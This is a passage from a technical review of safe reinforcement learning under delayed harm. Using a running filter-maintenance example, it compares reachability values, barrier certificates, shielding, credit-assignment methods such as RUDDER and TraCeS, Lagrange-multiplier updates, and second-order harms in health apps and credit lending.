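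They trained critics on CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, and checked whether the states above the threshold formed a safe region. A plain network earned an average return of 493, close to the 500 of the best version, but its critic satisfied the conditions for a safe region in only 48% of sampled states. Limiting the network's output to the possible range of values raised this to 75%. The usual training measures barely showed this difference. An agent can therefore perform well without reliably estimating which states make harm unavoidable, presumably because it rarely goes near them.

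### Learning points of no return from people and records

If someone can recognise a point of no return, the designer can apply the penalty there instead of waiting for the harm. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) does this for robots that have to stop and ask for help when they get stuck, for example after pushing an object off a table. The paper calls a state irreversible if the agent can't get back from it to where it started. An agent that enters one receives slightly less than the lowest possible reward at every step from then on. Because the penalty begins on entry, it doesn't have to grow with the delay before the harm, and the exponential factor in Thomas and colleagues' bound disappears.

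A person has to label only a few of the states. Once an agent enters an irreversible state, all later states are irreversible too, so a binary search can find the first one. The person labels the middle state of a recording, then the middle of the half that contains the first irreversible state, and so on. For a recording of 10,000 steps, this takes about 14 labels. The algorithm trains a classifier on the labels and uses it to apply the penalty and to signal when a person needs to intervene. On difficult object-handling tasks, it needed about 100 interventions in 3 million steps of training, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods.

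The method depends on how well a person can judge a state by looking at it. An object on the floor is easy to recognise, but a filter that will fail in 300 steps may look the same as a sound one. Classifier errors can also matter a great deal. Xie and colleagues bound the resulting loss in terms of δ, the classifier's largest error in any state. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is about 20,000δ times the range of the reward. No policy can lose more than 100 times that range, so the bound is informative only if δ is below 0.5%.

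In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021), Fatemi, Killian and colleagues define a medical dead-end as a state from which a patient will die whatever treatment follows. They look for such states in the intensive-care records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, using each patient's death or recovery as the label. One network summarises each patient's history as a state. Another estimates the lowest probability of death that any later treatment could achieve, and a third estimates the highest probability of recovery as a check on the second. Neither estimate uses discounting, which is possible because every record ends in death or recovery.

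The paper also proposes a rule for choosing treatments. The probability that a policy chooses a treatment should be at most one minus the probability that the treatment leads to a dead-end. For example, a treatment that leads to a dead-end 80% of the time should have at most a 20% chance of being chosen. The rule can be used to flag bad treatments without identifying the best one, which is useful when the records contain too few examples to compare all the alternatives. The paper concludes that dead-ends exist in the data, and that the treatments doctors gave sometimes differed from the ones the method classified as secure.

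These conclusions are hard to verify from past records. The definition covers every possible treatment, but the records include only those that doctors chose. Suppose 100 patients reach similar states, and 95 receive limited treatment and die. The other five receive aggressive treatment, and three survive. The state is not a dead-end, but the evidence for this comes from only five patients, and a 95% confidence interval for the survival rate with aggressive treatment runs from 15% to 95%. If no patient had received the aggressive treatment, the network could only have extrapolated its effect from other patients.

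Doctors also act on information that the records omit. If they give a drug mostly to patients who already look close to death, the drug can falsely appear to cause dead-ends. The method is therefore better suited to prompting a second look at a patient than to establishing that nothing can help. A false alarm would be especially dangerous if a hospital stopped treatment because of a predicted dead-end, since the patient's death would then appear to confirm the prediction.

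### Keeping the worst future cost instead of a sum

Control engineers have long used a different quantity, the reachability value. The designer defines a safety margin that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The value of a state is the lowest margin the agent will reach from it if it behaves as safely as possible. A negative value means harm is unavoidable. Because the value is a minimum rather than a discounted sum, a leak with a margin of −20 gives the state just after a skip a value of −20, whether the leak is 3 steps away or 3,000.

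Without discounting, the usual learning rule is not guaranteed to converge to a single answer. Fisac and colleagues therefore introduced a discounted version in 2019. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, build on this version, which in a deterministic environment is

V(s) = (1 − γ)g(s) + γ min{g(s), max V(s′)}

where g is the margin and the maximum is over the actions available. This brings back part of the original problem. Suppose the margin is 1 when there is no leak and −20 when there is one. Then the value of a state with a certain leak k steps ahead is 1 − 21γ^k:

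| Steps until the leak | Value (γ = 0.99) | Value (γ = 0.999) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −20 | −20 |
| 100 | −6.7 | −18.0 |
| 300 | −0.03 | −14.6 |
| 303 | just above 0 | −14.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | −6.7 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the method classifies the state correctly only if the leak is at most 302 steps away. This is almost the same delay at which the discounted cost of the leak fitted the budget. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the classification is exact only as the factor approaches 1. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) note in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* that training with related values tends to require gradually increasing the discount factor.

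A reachability value also can't support a budget, because it depends only on the worst moment. It is the same for a plant that leaks once as for one that leaks every week. It suits harm that must never happen, such as an explosion, and works best when the margin shrinks visibly as danger approaches, as with rising pressure in a tank. The filter's margin stays at 1 until the leak begins, so any earlier warning has to come from predicting the leak.

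### Checking that the agent can still recover

A barrier certificate avoids long predictions altogether. It is a function h that marks out a region of states, those where h is zero or more. Luo and Ma require three things of it:

1. The starting state is inside the region.
2. Every unsafe state is outside it.
3. From any state inside, the policy's next action leads to another state inside.

If all three conditions hold, the agent never leaves the region and so never causes harm. The argument covers any length of time, but the third condition involves only the next step, so no discounting is needed. For the plant, the region could be the states with no leak pending. A skip takes the plant out of this region at once, so the certificate rules it out however long the leak takes to appear.

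Finding a suitable region is the difficult part. A region that included the first 299 steps after a skip would fail the third condition only at the last step, and the algorithm would detect this failure only if its model predicted the leak there. The algorithm therefore needs some information about what happens just before the harm, though it never has to simulate all 300 steps.

Luo and Ma's algorithm starts with a policy that is safe but achieves almost nothing, and repeatedly improves the model, the certificate and the policy. To explore, it proposes several actions and takes one that the model predicts will keep the agent inside the region. If there is none, it uses the certified policy. In one task, the agent has to swing a rod as far as possible without passing 90 degrees. The algorithm had no accidents while training on the test tasks, whereas earlier methods had hundreds before they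 earned a decent reward. However, the states in these tasks had only two to four variables, and Luo and Ma do not claim a formal guarantee for the whole system, because its neural networks can be wrong.

Recovery-based shielding makes a similar check while the agent is running. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) assumes that the designer already has a simple backup controller and a set of states that the system never leaves under that controller. Before each action of the learned policy, the shield predicts the result of taking that action and then handing over to the backup controller for N steps. The action goes ahead if the system has a high enough probability of staying safe and returning to that set. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over.

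The risks permitted at each step add up to the total risk, so to keep the total below 1% over 1,000 steps, the designer can allow 0.001% at each step. The model of the environment is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The guarantee depends on those uncertainties being accurate. Goodall and Belardinelli report strong performance within the safety constraints on simulated control tasks.

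This reverses the effect of a short horizon. A planner that checks 50 steps ahead for harm allows a skipped filter change, because the leak occurs 250 steps beyond the horizon. A shield with the same horizon refuses the skip, because it finds no way to return within 50 steps to a state with no pending leak. The shield's horizon only has to cover the time a recovery takes, and if it is too short, the shield refuses some actions that are safe. But the designer has to know which states are safe to return to. If that set included plants with worn filters, the shield would allow the skip.

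Discounting becomes less harmful for the same reason. Yun and colleagues train a backup policy to return to a small, certified set of states. If the policy arrives safely after N steps, the starting state has a value of β^N, where β is a discount factor below 1. If the policy never arrives, or causes harm on the way, the value is 0. With β at 0.99, an arrival after 10 steps has a value of 0.90 and an arrival after 300 steps has a value of 0.05. The value is a poor measure of how much harm is at stake, but it still shows whether the policy arrives safely, because every safe arrival has a value above zero. Discounting does make a late recovery hard to distinguish from no recovery, but that mistake is much less dangerous than confusing a late harm with no harm, which can happen when a cost is discounted.

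Yun and colleagues check safety at each decision by simulating the backup policy rather than relying on the learned value. Their system changes the agent's action as little as possible while keeping a safe return available. They tested it on a simulated vehicle that had to stay in its lane and on a quadrotor flying a vertical loop beneath a ceiling. In both tasks, the path the agent had to follow was designed to leave the safe region. None of the 10,000 test episodes on either task ended in a violation. The guarantee requires known, deterministic dynamics and a starting state from which the backup policy can return, so it would not apply to a plant whose wear dynamics are unknown.

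### When the agent is too cautious

An agent can avoid all harm by doing almost nothing, so a count of accidents alone can't show whether a method works well. In the lane-keeping test by Yun and colleagues, four methods had no violations but differed greatly in how closely they followed the required path. Some deviation was unavoidable because the path left the lane.

| Method | Typical sideways error (metres) |
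| --- | --- |
| Learned backup policy | 0.53 |
| Hand-designed backup policy | 0.97 |
| Large fixed penalty for violations | 1.11 |
| Precomputed barrier function | 1.75 |

The two versions with a backup policy differ only in how well that policy recovers. The learned policy could return safely from 33% of sampled states, compared with 23% for the hand-designed one, which gave the agent more freedom to move. On the quadrotor, the learned policy could recover from 69% of relevant states near the ceiling, compared with 36% for the hand-designed one, and the typical position error fell from 1.34 to 0.59 metres. A better recovery method can therefore let an agent act less cautiously without reducing safety.

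Adding the safety check only after training also makes the agent worse at its task. Rao and colleagues compared a policy trained for both reward and safety with a reward-seeking policy that a separate safety filter overrides near the edge of the safe region. The filtered agent earned less reward in ten of eleven simulated tasks. On one walking robot, it earned 973, compared with 2,870 for the jointly trained policy. Part of the loss probably occurs because the filtered policy was trained without the filter and keeps triggering it. When Yun and colleagues added their safety check to an already trained policy, the policy remained safe but followed the path 41–45% less accurately than one trained with the check.

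If the model is uncertain about a region, a careful method has to treat that region as dangerous, and an agent that never goes there collects no data that could correct the model. Luo and Ma add a term to their training objective that rewards larger certified regions, partly to keep the agent exploring. When Thomas and colleagues raised the penalty C, the robots had fewer accidents but learned their tasks more slowly. Tan and colleagues saw the same tradeoff in their critics, whose safe regions tended to shrink as they became more reliable during training.

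## Tracing a late cost back to its cause

Many of the remedies described so far depend on knowing which actions lead to harm. But a learner often gets only a single cost, late in a long run, and has to work out which of hundreds of earlier actions caused it.

A cost critic that bootstraps at every step carries a late cost back slowly. In the filter example, the first leak changes only the estimate for the step when it happens. The next run changes the estimate for the step before that, and so on, so the skip's estimate doesn't change until about the 300th run. If each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way to its target and the critic doesn't discount, the skip's estimated cost takes about 3,000 runs to reach half its true value of 20.

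*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer et al., 2018) proves that the number of updates needed to trace a cost back to its cause can grow exponentially with the delay. This happens, for example, if the critic averages all its past targets equally, so that the nth update closes 1/n of the gap between its estimate and the new target. The cost then moves back only about ln n steps in n runs, so covering 300 steps would take about e³⁰⁰, or 10¹³⁰, runs.

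The alternative is to assign each action the total cost of the rest of the run. The skip then gets the leak's cost after a single run, but so does every other action before the leak. Each action also gets the costs of later, unrelated decisions. Suppose a run contains ten filter changes, the agent skips each with probability 1/2, and every skip causes a leak. The last nine decisions give the total a standard deviation of 30, which is larger than the first decision's effect of 20. Measuring that effect with a standard error of 10 takes about 36 runs, or about 400 if each run contains a hundred decisions.

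### Redistributing the total

RUDDER, the method of Arjona-Medina and colleagues, turns the search for causes into a prediction problem:

1. A neural network reads the record of a finished run from the beginning and predicts the run's total reward at every step.
2. Each step's new reward is the change in the prediction at that step.
3. A correction at the end adds whatever the predictions missed, so the run keeps its original total.

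The same method could redistribute costs. For the filter, a good network would predict a total cost of 0 until the skip and 20 from then on, so the method would assign the full 20 to the skip and nothing to the leak. With perfect predictions, the expected future cost after any step is zero, so the learner only has to average immediate costs. The same policies remain optimal because each run's total cost is unchanged. The proof assumes no discounting.

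The network could still assign credit to the wrong step. If the state records that a leak is pending, the network can predict the total from the last few states without using the skip. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this problem "explaining away". To prevent it, they give the network the difference between each step and the previous one, so a flag that stays on for 300 steps appears in the input only when it first comes on. They also use a recurrent network with a memory, because its prediction tends to stay the same unless it stores something new. A network without memory has to predict the total again at every step, and its errors look like rewards.

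In one test, an agent has to cross a grid to defuse a time bomb. Its attempt succeeds only half the time, and success earns a reward of 1,000 at the end of the episode. Each step towards the bomb has a small penalty and each step away earns a small reward, so running away looks better until the agent learns about the late reward. RUDDER learned this faster than the standard methods at every delay tested, and its advantage appeared to grow exponentially with the delay.

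The gains on 52 Atari games were smaller. Adding RUDDER to PPO raised final scores on 29 games and lowered them on 23. The improvements were considerable on four games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues selected because the rewards are delayed. They acknowledge that the recurrent network has trouble with very long sequences. On Atari it processed 500 frames at a time, so it could not have connected an action with a consequence thousands of frames later.

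*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several simpler successors. One learns a value for every step so that the values add up to the run's total, another fits the total using only a random subset of the steps, and a third divides the total equally among all the steps. Even with equal shares, the skip can stand out over many runs, because every run that contains it has a high total.

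Moving a cost earlier also raises its weight if the algorithm discounts costs:

| Where the leak's cost of 20 goes | Discounted cost (γ_c = 0.99) |
| --- | --- |
| All at the leak, step 300 | 0.98 |
| Equal shares over steps 0 to 300 | 6.3 |
| All at the skip, step 0 | 20 |

The extra weight usually helps when the cost is a harm, because it undoes some of the discounting. But the size of the correction depends on where the network happens to place the cost.

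### Learning costs from safety labels

RUDDER needs a number for each run, but for many harms a person can say only whether the behaviour was acceptable. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) presents a method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), that learns a cost function from such judgements. An evaluator views a whole run, divided into segments, and judges whether each segment contains an unsafe state. The designer still has to set the budget.

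One way to learn from these labels is to estimate the probability that each step is safe and multiply the probabilities over the segment. In a long segment, the product falls towards zero and training becomes unstable. RLSF instead gives every state the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier. A state-action pair gets a cost of 1 if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones, and 0 otherwise.

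Given enough data, an unsafe state always gets a cost, because every segment that contains it is unsafe. Safe states that often appear alongside unsafe ones get a cost too. The learned cost is therefore never too low, so a policy that meets the budget on the learned cost also meets it on the true cost.

In the filter example, however, the unsafe state is the leak. If each segment lasts 20 steps, the skip falls in a segment that the evaluator correctly labels safe. If the segment is the whole run, the skip can be assigned a cost, but so can every step of the 300-step wait. Chirra and colleagues point out that shorter segments cause fewer safe states to be misclassified. When harm is delayed, though, shorter segments also separate the cause from the unsafe label.

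### TraCeS

Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, assume that the agent knows neither the cost function nor the budget. It has only accept-or-reject labels, which record whether a run has broken an unknown limit by a given step. The labels can come at checkpoints during the run or only at the end. The method works as follows:

1. A recurrent network reads the run and keeps a summary of it so far.
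2. At each step, the network outputs a credit pₜ between 0 and 1. This is the factor by which the predicted probability of no violation so far falls at that step.
3. The product of the credits up to a labelled step is the predicted probability of an "accept" label there. Training adjusts the network to fit the labels.
4. Each step gets a cost of −ln pₜ, and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier trains the policy on these costs. The policy also receives the network's summary, since the cost depends on the history.

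Here is an example with four steps:

| Step | Credit | Probability of no violation so far | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

The run has a 19% chance of acceptance and a total cost of 1.65, nearly all of it from step 2. Taking logarithms turns the product of credits into a sum of costs, which is the form constrained algorithms need.

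The designer chooses how often runs should be acceptable. Low and colleagues use 90%, which gives a budget of −ln 0.9 = 0.105. If all other runs were certain to be acceptable, a policy could produce runs like this one 12% of the time and still meet the 90% requirement, but it could produce them only 6% of the time and stay within the budget. The budget is never looser than the original requirement, so a policy that stays within the budget also meets the requirement if the network's probabilities are right.

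Because no credit can exceed 1, the predicted probability of no violation can never rise. This reflects the method's central assumption that later actions cannot undo a violation. The assumption holds for a running total of costs, which stays above its limit after exceeding it. It fits less well when an agent can repair a mistake, because no later credit can raise the probability that an earlier one lowered.

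Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated robot tasks:

- In four tasks, the robot had to run fast without breaking a speed limit.
- In four, it had to circle an area without crossing its boundaries.
- In four, it had to run between safety boundaries.

Each unsafe step had a cost of 1, and the limit was 25 per run. TraCeS received only labels at every 5th or 20th step, not the costs or the limit. The table shows the number of tasks on which the mean cost over eight training runs was within the limit.

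| Method | What it knows | Tasks within the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier | True cost and limit | 7 of 12 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier (explained below) | True cost and limit | 11 of 12 |
| RLSF | Limit | 7 of 8 |
| Simple network that estimates the cost and limit | Neither | 5 of 12 |
| TraCeS | Neither | 12 of 12 |

TraCeS earned less reward than PPO with the true cost on 11 of the 12 tasks, by up to 21%. It used between about 2,600 and 8,800 labelled runs, fewer than the simple network on ten of the 12 tasks and fewer than RLSF on six of the eight tasks where both were tested. With 1,000 labelled runs, it stayed within the limit on every task, whereas the simple network did so on two. TraCeS needs fewer labels partly because it selects the runs for which its network's cost estimate is least certain. A version that chose runs at random exceeded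 the limit on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and on one of the running tasks.

Labelling a run can take many judgements, though. A run of 1,000 steps with a checkpoint every 20 steps has 50 checkpoints, so 1,000 such runs could require 50,000 judgements. Because violations are irreversible, the binary search that Xie and colleagues use would reduce this to about six judgements per run.

The next table gives the mean cost when some of the labels were wrong, with 1,000 labelled runs and a limit of 25.

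| Task | No wrong labels | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
| Hopper | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 |
| AntRun | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 |
| CarRun | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 |

Low and colleagues describe TraCeS as robust to moderate noise. Their results support this on three of the tasks, but on Hopper the mean cost exceeded the limit even with only 5% of labels wrong. They also tested TraCeS with human labels on a task where a robot had to stay upright for 150 steps. With 100 labelled runs, 67% of TraCeS's test runs were acceptable, compared with 50% for RLSF, but each method was trained only three times.

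The test most relevant to delayed harm used only one label per run, assigned at the end. With 5,000 labelled runs, the mean cost exceeded the limit on two of four tasks, reaching 50.8 on one.

### Does the credit identify the cause?

The robot tasks assign a cost to an unsafe step as soon as it happens, so they don't test whether TraCeS can find the cause of a late harm. Low and colleagues found that the costs TraCeS assigns tend to peak near the step when the task's running total passes 25. Earlier unsafe steps added just as much to that total, so the peak shows when the violation happened but doesn't identify all the steps that caused it.

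Checkpoint labels would have the same effect in the filter example. Nothing leaks until step 300, so the correct label twenty steps after a skip is "accept", as it is at every later checkpoint before the leak. A network that fits these labels must keep the probability of no violation near 1 until the leak and assign the cost there. With a single label at the end, only the product of all the credits matters, so the network could assign the cost to the skip, the leak or a step in between, and the training objective does not favour the skip.

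The step at which the cost is recorded matters because later costs are discounted. Low and colleagues list a discount factor of 0.99 among their settings and cap the cost of any one step at 7. A cost of 7 at step 300 then counts as 0.34, so the leak can occur in up to 31% of runs without exceeding a budget of 0.105. If the same cost were recorded at the skip, the leak could occur in only 1.5% of runs.

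RUDDER predicts a run's total cost, so in a single run it gives the credit to the moment when the outcome becomes predictable. Suppose again that a skip raises the chance of a leak from 5% to 30%, and that a pressure reading at step 250 shows whether the leak is coming. The predicted cost rises from 1 to 6 at the skip. In a run that leaks, it then rises to 20 at step 250, so the agent's action at that step gets a cost of 14. In a run that doesn't leak, the prediction falls to 0 and the same step gets −6. Over many runs, the costs at step 250 average to zero (0.3 × 14 − 0.7 × 6), while the skip keeps its cost of 5, which is the harm it adds.

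Averaging doesn't help if something missing from the record influences both the action and the harm. Suppose plant operators sometimes hear a leak developing and open a relief valve, which limits the damage. The record includes the valve opening but not the noise. If the valve opens in 80 rejected runs and 20 accepted ones, RLSF gives opening it a cost of 1, and the agent learns to keep it shut. TraCeS could make the same mistake, because a step can predict harm without causing it. Low and colleagues explain that steps "diagnostic of violation", meaning those disproportionately associated with rejected runs, tend to get low credits and therefore high costs.

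### The lag in the Lagrange multiplier

The Lagrangian method has a second lag, because λ rises only after the algorithm measures a cost above the budget. Suppose an agent trains in batches of 100 steps, with one filter change due in each batch. It skips the change whenever 20λ is less than 1, so it keeps skipping until λ reaches 0.05. The budget is 1 per batch and the step size is 0.001, so a batch with a leak raises λ by 0.019 and a batch without one lowers it by 0.001.

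| Delay before the leak | Skips before the agent first stops | λ after the resulting leaks | Later pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 0.057 | 1 skip every 20 batches |
| 3 batches (300 steps) | 6 | 0.114 | 4 skips in a row every 80 batches |
| 30 batches (3,000 steps) | 33 | 0.627 | 32 skips in a row every 640 batches |

The later pattern meets the budget on average in every row, but with a longer delay, the leaks come in longer bursts. The agent keeps skipping until enough leaks have arrived to raise λ. After the agent stops, leaks from earlier skips keep raising λ, which then takes a long time to fall.

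Even without delayed harm, the usual update causes overshoot and oscillation. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain this by treating λ as the output of a controller. The usual rule is integral control, in which λ is the running sum of past excess cost. The sum keeps growing until the cost returns to the budget, so λ is at its highest just when the excess has disappeared, and it pushes the cost well below the budget before it falls. They add two terms to give a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard tool in engineering:

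λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Here Δ is the current excess cost, I is the accumulated excess, and ∂ is the increase in cost since the last measurement, or zero if the cost fell. The constants K_P, K_I and K_D weight the proportional, integral and derivative terms. The proportional term reacts immediately and disappears when the excess does. The derivative term can raise λ when the cost is increasing but still below the budget.

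On the Safety Gym robot tasks, adding the proportional term damped most of the oscillations and kept rewards high over a wide range of settings. Raising K_I alone also removed the oscillations, but it made λ swing between extremes and reduced the reward. In later tests by Low and colleagues, PID exceeded the limit on one of 12 tasks, compared with five for the ordinary multiplier.

PID shortens only part of the lag. With a delay of three batches, a strong proportional term could stop the agent as soon as the first leak appeared, after four skips instead of six. It could not stop the agent earlier, because the measured cost is zero until then. If the algorithm correctly assigned the cost to the skip that caused it, even the ordinary multiplier would stop the agent after three skips.

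A newer method, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, report, reduces overshoot further. Structural Dual Adaptation (SDLA) computes λ afresh from each batch of runs, using

λ = β(c + m − d), limited to between 0 and a maximum

Here c is the average cost and β sets the strength of the response. The term m is also an average of the cost, but it gives more weight to runs with a high reward after the penalty. Since m depends on λ, a short numerical search finds the value of λ that satisfies the equation.

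SDLA can start penalising cost before the average exceeds the budget. Suppose the budget is 25 and every run has a cost of 20. With β at 0.1, λ is 0.1 × (20 + 20 − 25) = 1.5, whereas the ordinary rule would lower λ. The penalty starts even earlier if the most rewarding runs are also the most harmful. Suppose half the runs have a reward of 10 and a cost of 20, and the other half have a reward of 5 and no cost. The average cost c is 10, and m is close to 20 when λ is zero, so c + m is about 30, which exceeds the budget and makes λ positive.

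Yu and colleagues compared SDLA with the ordinary multiplier over the whole of training, with PPO as the underlying algorithm and a budget of 25:

| Task | Multiplier | Updates with cost above the budget | Average overshoot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | Ordinary | 38.7% | 3.25 |
| Ant | SDLA | 6.7% | 0.18 |
| Walker2d | Ordinary | 41.7% | 4.90 |
| Walker2d | SDLA | 13.0% | 1.41 |

The average overshoot fell by 94% on Ant and 71% on Walker2d, with similar final rewards. Some of the gain could come from aiming below the budget, so Yu and colleagues also tried a version with a fixed safety margin. That version exceeded the budget in 24.8% of updates on Ant, which suggests the adaptive part of SDLA matters too.

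This comparison did not include PID. On HASARD, a benchmark in which the agent sees images from its own viewpoint, SDLA's average cost met the budget in all 18 settings and PID's met it in nine. However, PID's average never exceeded the budget by more than 5%, and its results came from archived runs, not new ones.

SDLA's early response depends on costs that already appear in the batch. If the leaks occur after the batch ends, c and m are both zero, and so is λ. Credit assignment has the same limit when harm occurs after the record ends. RUDDER has no cost to redistribute, RLSF gets only "safe" labels, and TraCeS learns credits close to 1. A better network would not help, because no cost or label in the data distinguishes a run where a filter change was skipped from one where it wasn't.

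## Harm that comes through people's reactions

If the simulator doesn't model how people react to the agent, second-order costs such as the pump failure at the plant never appear in the training data, so longer episodes or better credit assignment won't reveal them.

To include a second-order cost, the designer has to add a variable z to the model's state, alongside the physical state s, for what people believe, want or will tolerate. The transition rule must then give the probability of the next pair, P(s′, z′ | s, z, a), so that an action can change z and z can change what happens later. For the plant, z could be the share of inspections that the operators carry out. Each skipped filter change that causes no trouble lowers z, and a lower z makes a pump failure more likely. With z in the state, the problem is an ordinary CMDP, usually one with a delayed cost.

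### The cost of one more notification

Suppose an app reminds a patient to take a tablet, and each notification cuts the patient's response rate by 2%. After 100 notifications, the rate falls to 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, of its starting value. If the patient is expected to respond 30 more times during the treatment, one extra notification now reduces that expected number by 0.02 × 30 = 0.6. This loss occurs on later days, so a count of immediate responses doesn't include it.

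The figure of 30 could arise as follows. The app sends a reminder every evening for 70 days, and the patient responds to 80% of them at first and to fewer later, giving 30.3 responses in total. The designer considers adding a midday message, which would get a response 25% of the time at first. Sending one on the first day adds 0.25 immediate responses but reduces the total by 0.35 once later losses are included. The table shows what happens if the app sends the midday message every day.

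| | Evening only | Midday and evening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responses on the first day | 0.80 | 1.03 |
| Responses in 28 days | 17.3 | 17.7 |
| Responses in 70 days | 30.3 | 24.6 |
| Evening response rate after 70 days | 19% | 5% |

The extra messages look worthwhile for the first month. If the patient takes the tablet only after responding to the evening reminder, the extra messages also raise missed tablets from 40 to 51.

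In this example, z is the patient's remaining willingness to respond, which the agent can work out by counting past notifications. Real patients tire of messages at different rates and may recover after a quiet week, so an agent usually has to estimate z from their behaviour.

### Prompts and surveys in health apps

Asking patients how they are can eventually annoy them. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that decides each day whether to send a survey and then whether to send a walking suggestion. The paper splits the value of a survey into an immediate effect and a delayed effect. The immediate effect is any improvement in that day's decision, which is never negative because the agent can ignore the answer. The delayed effect is the change in the patient's later state, which can be negative.

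For example, suppose a suggestion is worth 2 if the patient is receptive and −1 if not, and the two are equally likely. Without a survey, the agent does best by sending the suggestion, for an average of 0.5. With a survey, the agent sends it only to a receptive patient, for an average of 1. The survey therefore raises today's average reward by 0.5, and the agent should skip the survey if it would lower later rewards by more than that.

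Gao and colleagues tested their algorithm on 42 simulated users, each based on a participant in a trial of HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking. Too many surveys or suggestions lower a simulated user's engagement, which makes later suggestions less effective. When surveys did no harm, an agent that always sent them did best, and the new algorithm came close. When surveys did some harm, the new algorithm did significantly better than the alternatives in some settings, but in others an agent that never sent surveys did best. In those settings the new algorithm started badly and improved faster later, because it first had to learn how much harm its surveys caused, and with real patients it would learn this by burdening them.

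Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*, describe an agent for ADAPT, a trial with heart patients due to start in autumn 2026. The agent will choose when to send activity suggestions to about 75 patients, up to twice a day for 36 weeks. Its reward is a weekly survey score for how patients feel about being active. The designers assume that a suggestion can affect this score in two ways:

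- It can make the patient walk more and look forward to activity, which raises the next week's score.
- It can be a nuisance, so that the patient uses the app less and finds it less useful. This makes the patient less keen on activity the following week and lowers the score a week after that.

The agent's state includes an estimate of how useful the patient finds the app, so the agent can in principle learn to avoid the second effect. In 200 simulated trials, a discount factor of 0.9 per week worked better than 0.5. A factor of 0.5 gives an outcome four weeks away only 6% of its full weight.

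However, the basic algorithm with the higher discount factor did no better than sending suggestions at random. The only version that beat random suggestions combined potential-based shaping with reward redistribution, the idea behind RUDDER. Its gain was small except in a simulator where the benefits of suggestions were unusually strong. Modelling the burden on patients is therefore feasible, but there is little evidence so far that an agent can learn from one patient's data how to reduce it.

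The simulator may also understate the burden. Liu, Cho and colleagues built it from the data of 28 people who had completed an earlier 12-week trial, after excluding eight others who had provided too little. People who find the messages tiresome are probably more likely to drop out or stop answering surveys, so the simulator may leave out many of the people the messages bothered most.

### Lending rules that lower credit scores

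A rule that protects people from one harm can cause another through its later effects. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model a bank that lends to two groups, one of which has lower credit scores on average. A borrower who repays gains 75 points, and one who defaults loses 150. The lower score then affects how other lenders treat that borrower. If a borrower repays with probability p, the expected change in score is

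75p − 150(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is above two-thirds. The bank has a different break-even point, which depends on how much it loses from a default compared with what it earns from a repaid loan. In the table, a repaid loan earns the bank 1.

| Chance of repayment | Expected change in score | Bank's profit if a default loses 4 | Bank's profit if a default loses 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
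| 95% | +64 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 80% | +30 | 0 | −1.2 |
| 67% | 0 | −0.67 | −2.7 |
| 50% | −38 | −1.5 | −4.5 |

A bank that only maximises profit stops lending well before loans start to lower the average borrower's score. A common fairness rule changes this by requiring the bank to lend to the same share of each group. The bank can comply by lending less to the larger group or more to the smaller one. If the disadvantaged group is small, the bank loses less money by lending to more people in that group, including some who will probably default.

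Liu, Dean and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with a population that was 18% black and 82% white. The equal-lending rule lowered the black group's average score when a default lost the bank 4, but not when a default lost it 10, because the larger loss made the bank lend less to everyone. A second rule, which equalises lending rates among people who would repay, didn't lower average scores in either case. But they prove that in other populations the second rule can lower scores, or lead the bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would without any rule.

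The repayment rates come from real data, but the score changes of +75 and −150 are assumptions. If a default lowered the score by only 75 points, loans would help any borrower with more than a 50% chance of repaying. The model also covers only one round of lending, and the damage could compound over several. If each point of credit score changes the chance of repayment by 0.1 percentage points, a borrower who starts with a 60% chance loses an average of 15 points from the first loan and 117 points over five loans. Liu, Dean and colleagues chose one round partly because, over longer periods, changes in the wider economy might matter more than lending decisions.

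The equal-lending rule resembles a budget in constrained reinforcement learning because it limits something the bank can measure on the day it lends. The bank can meet that limit exactly while the harm grows. Liu, Dean and colleagues suggest instead maximising the disadvantaged group's expected gain in score, with a limit on how much profit the bank gives up. This targets the later effect, but it works only if the bank can predict that effect reasonably well.

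### Recommenders that change what people want

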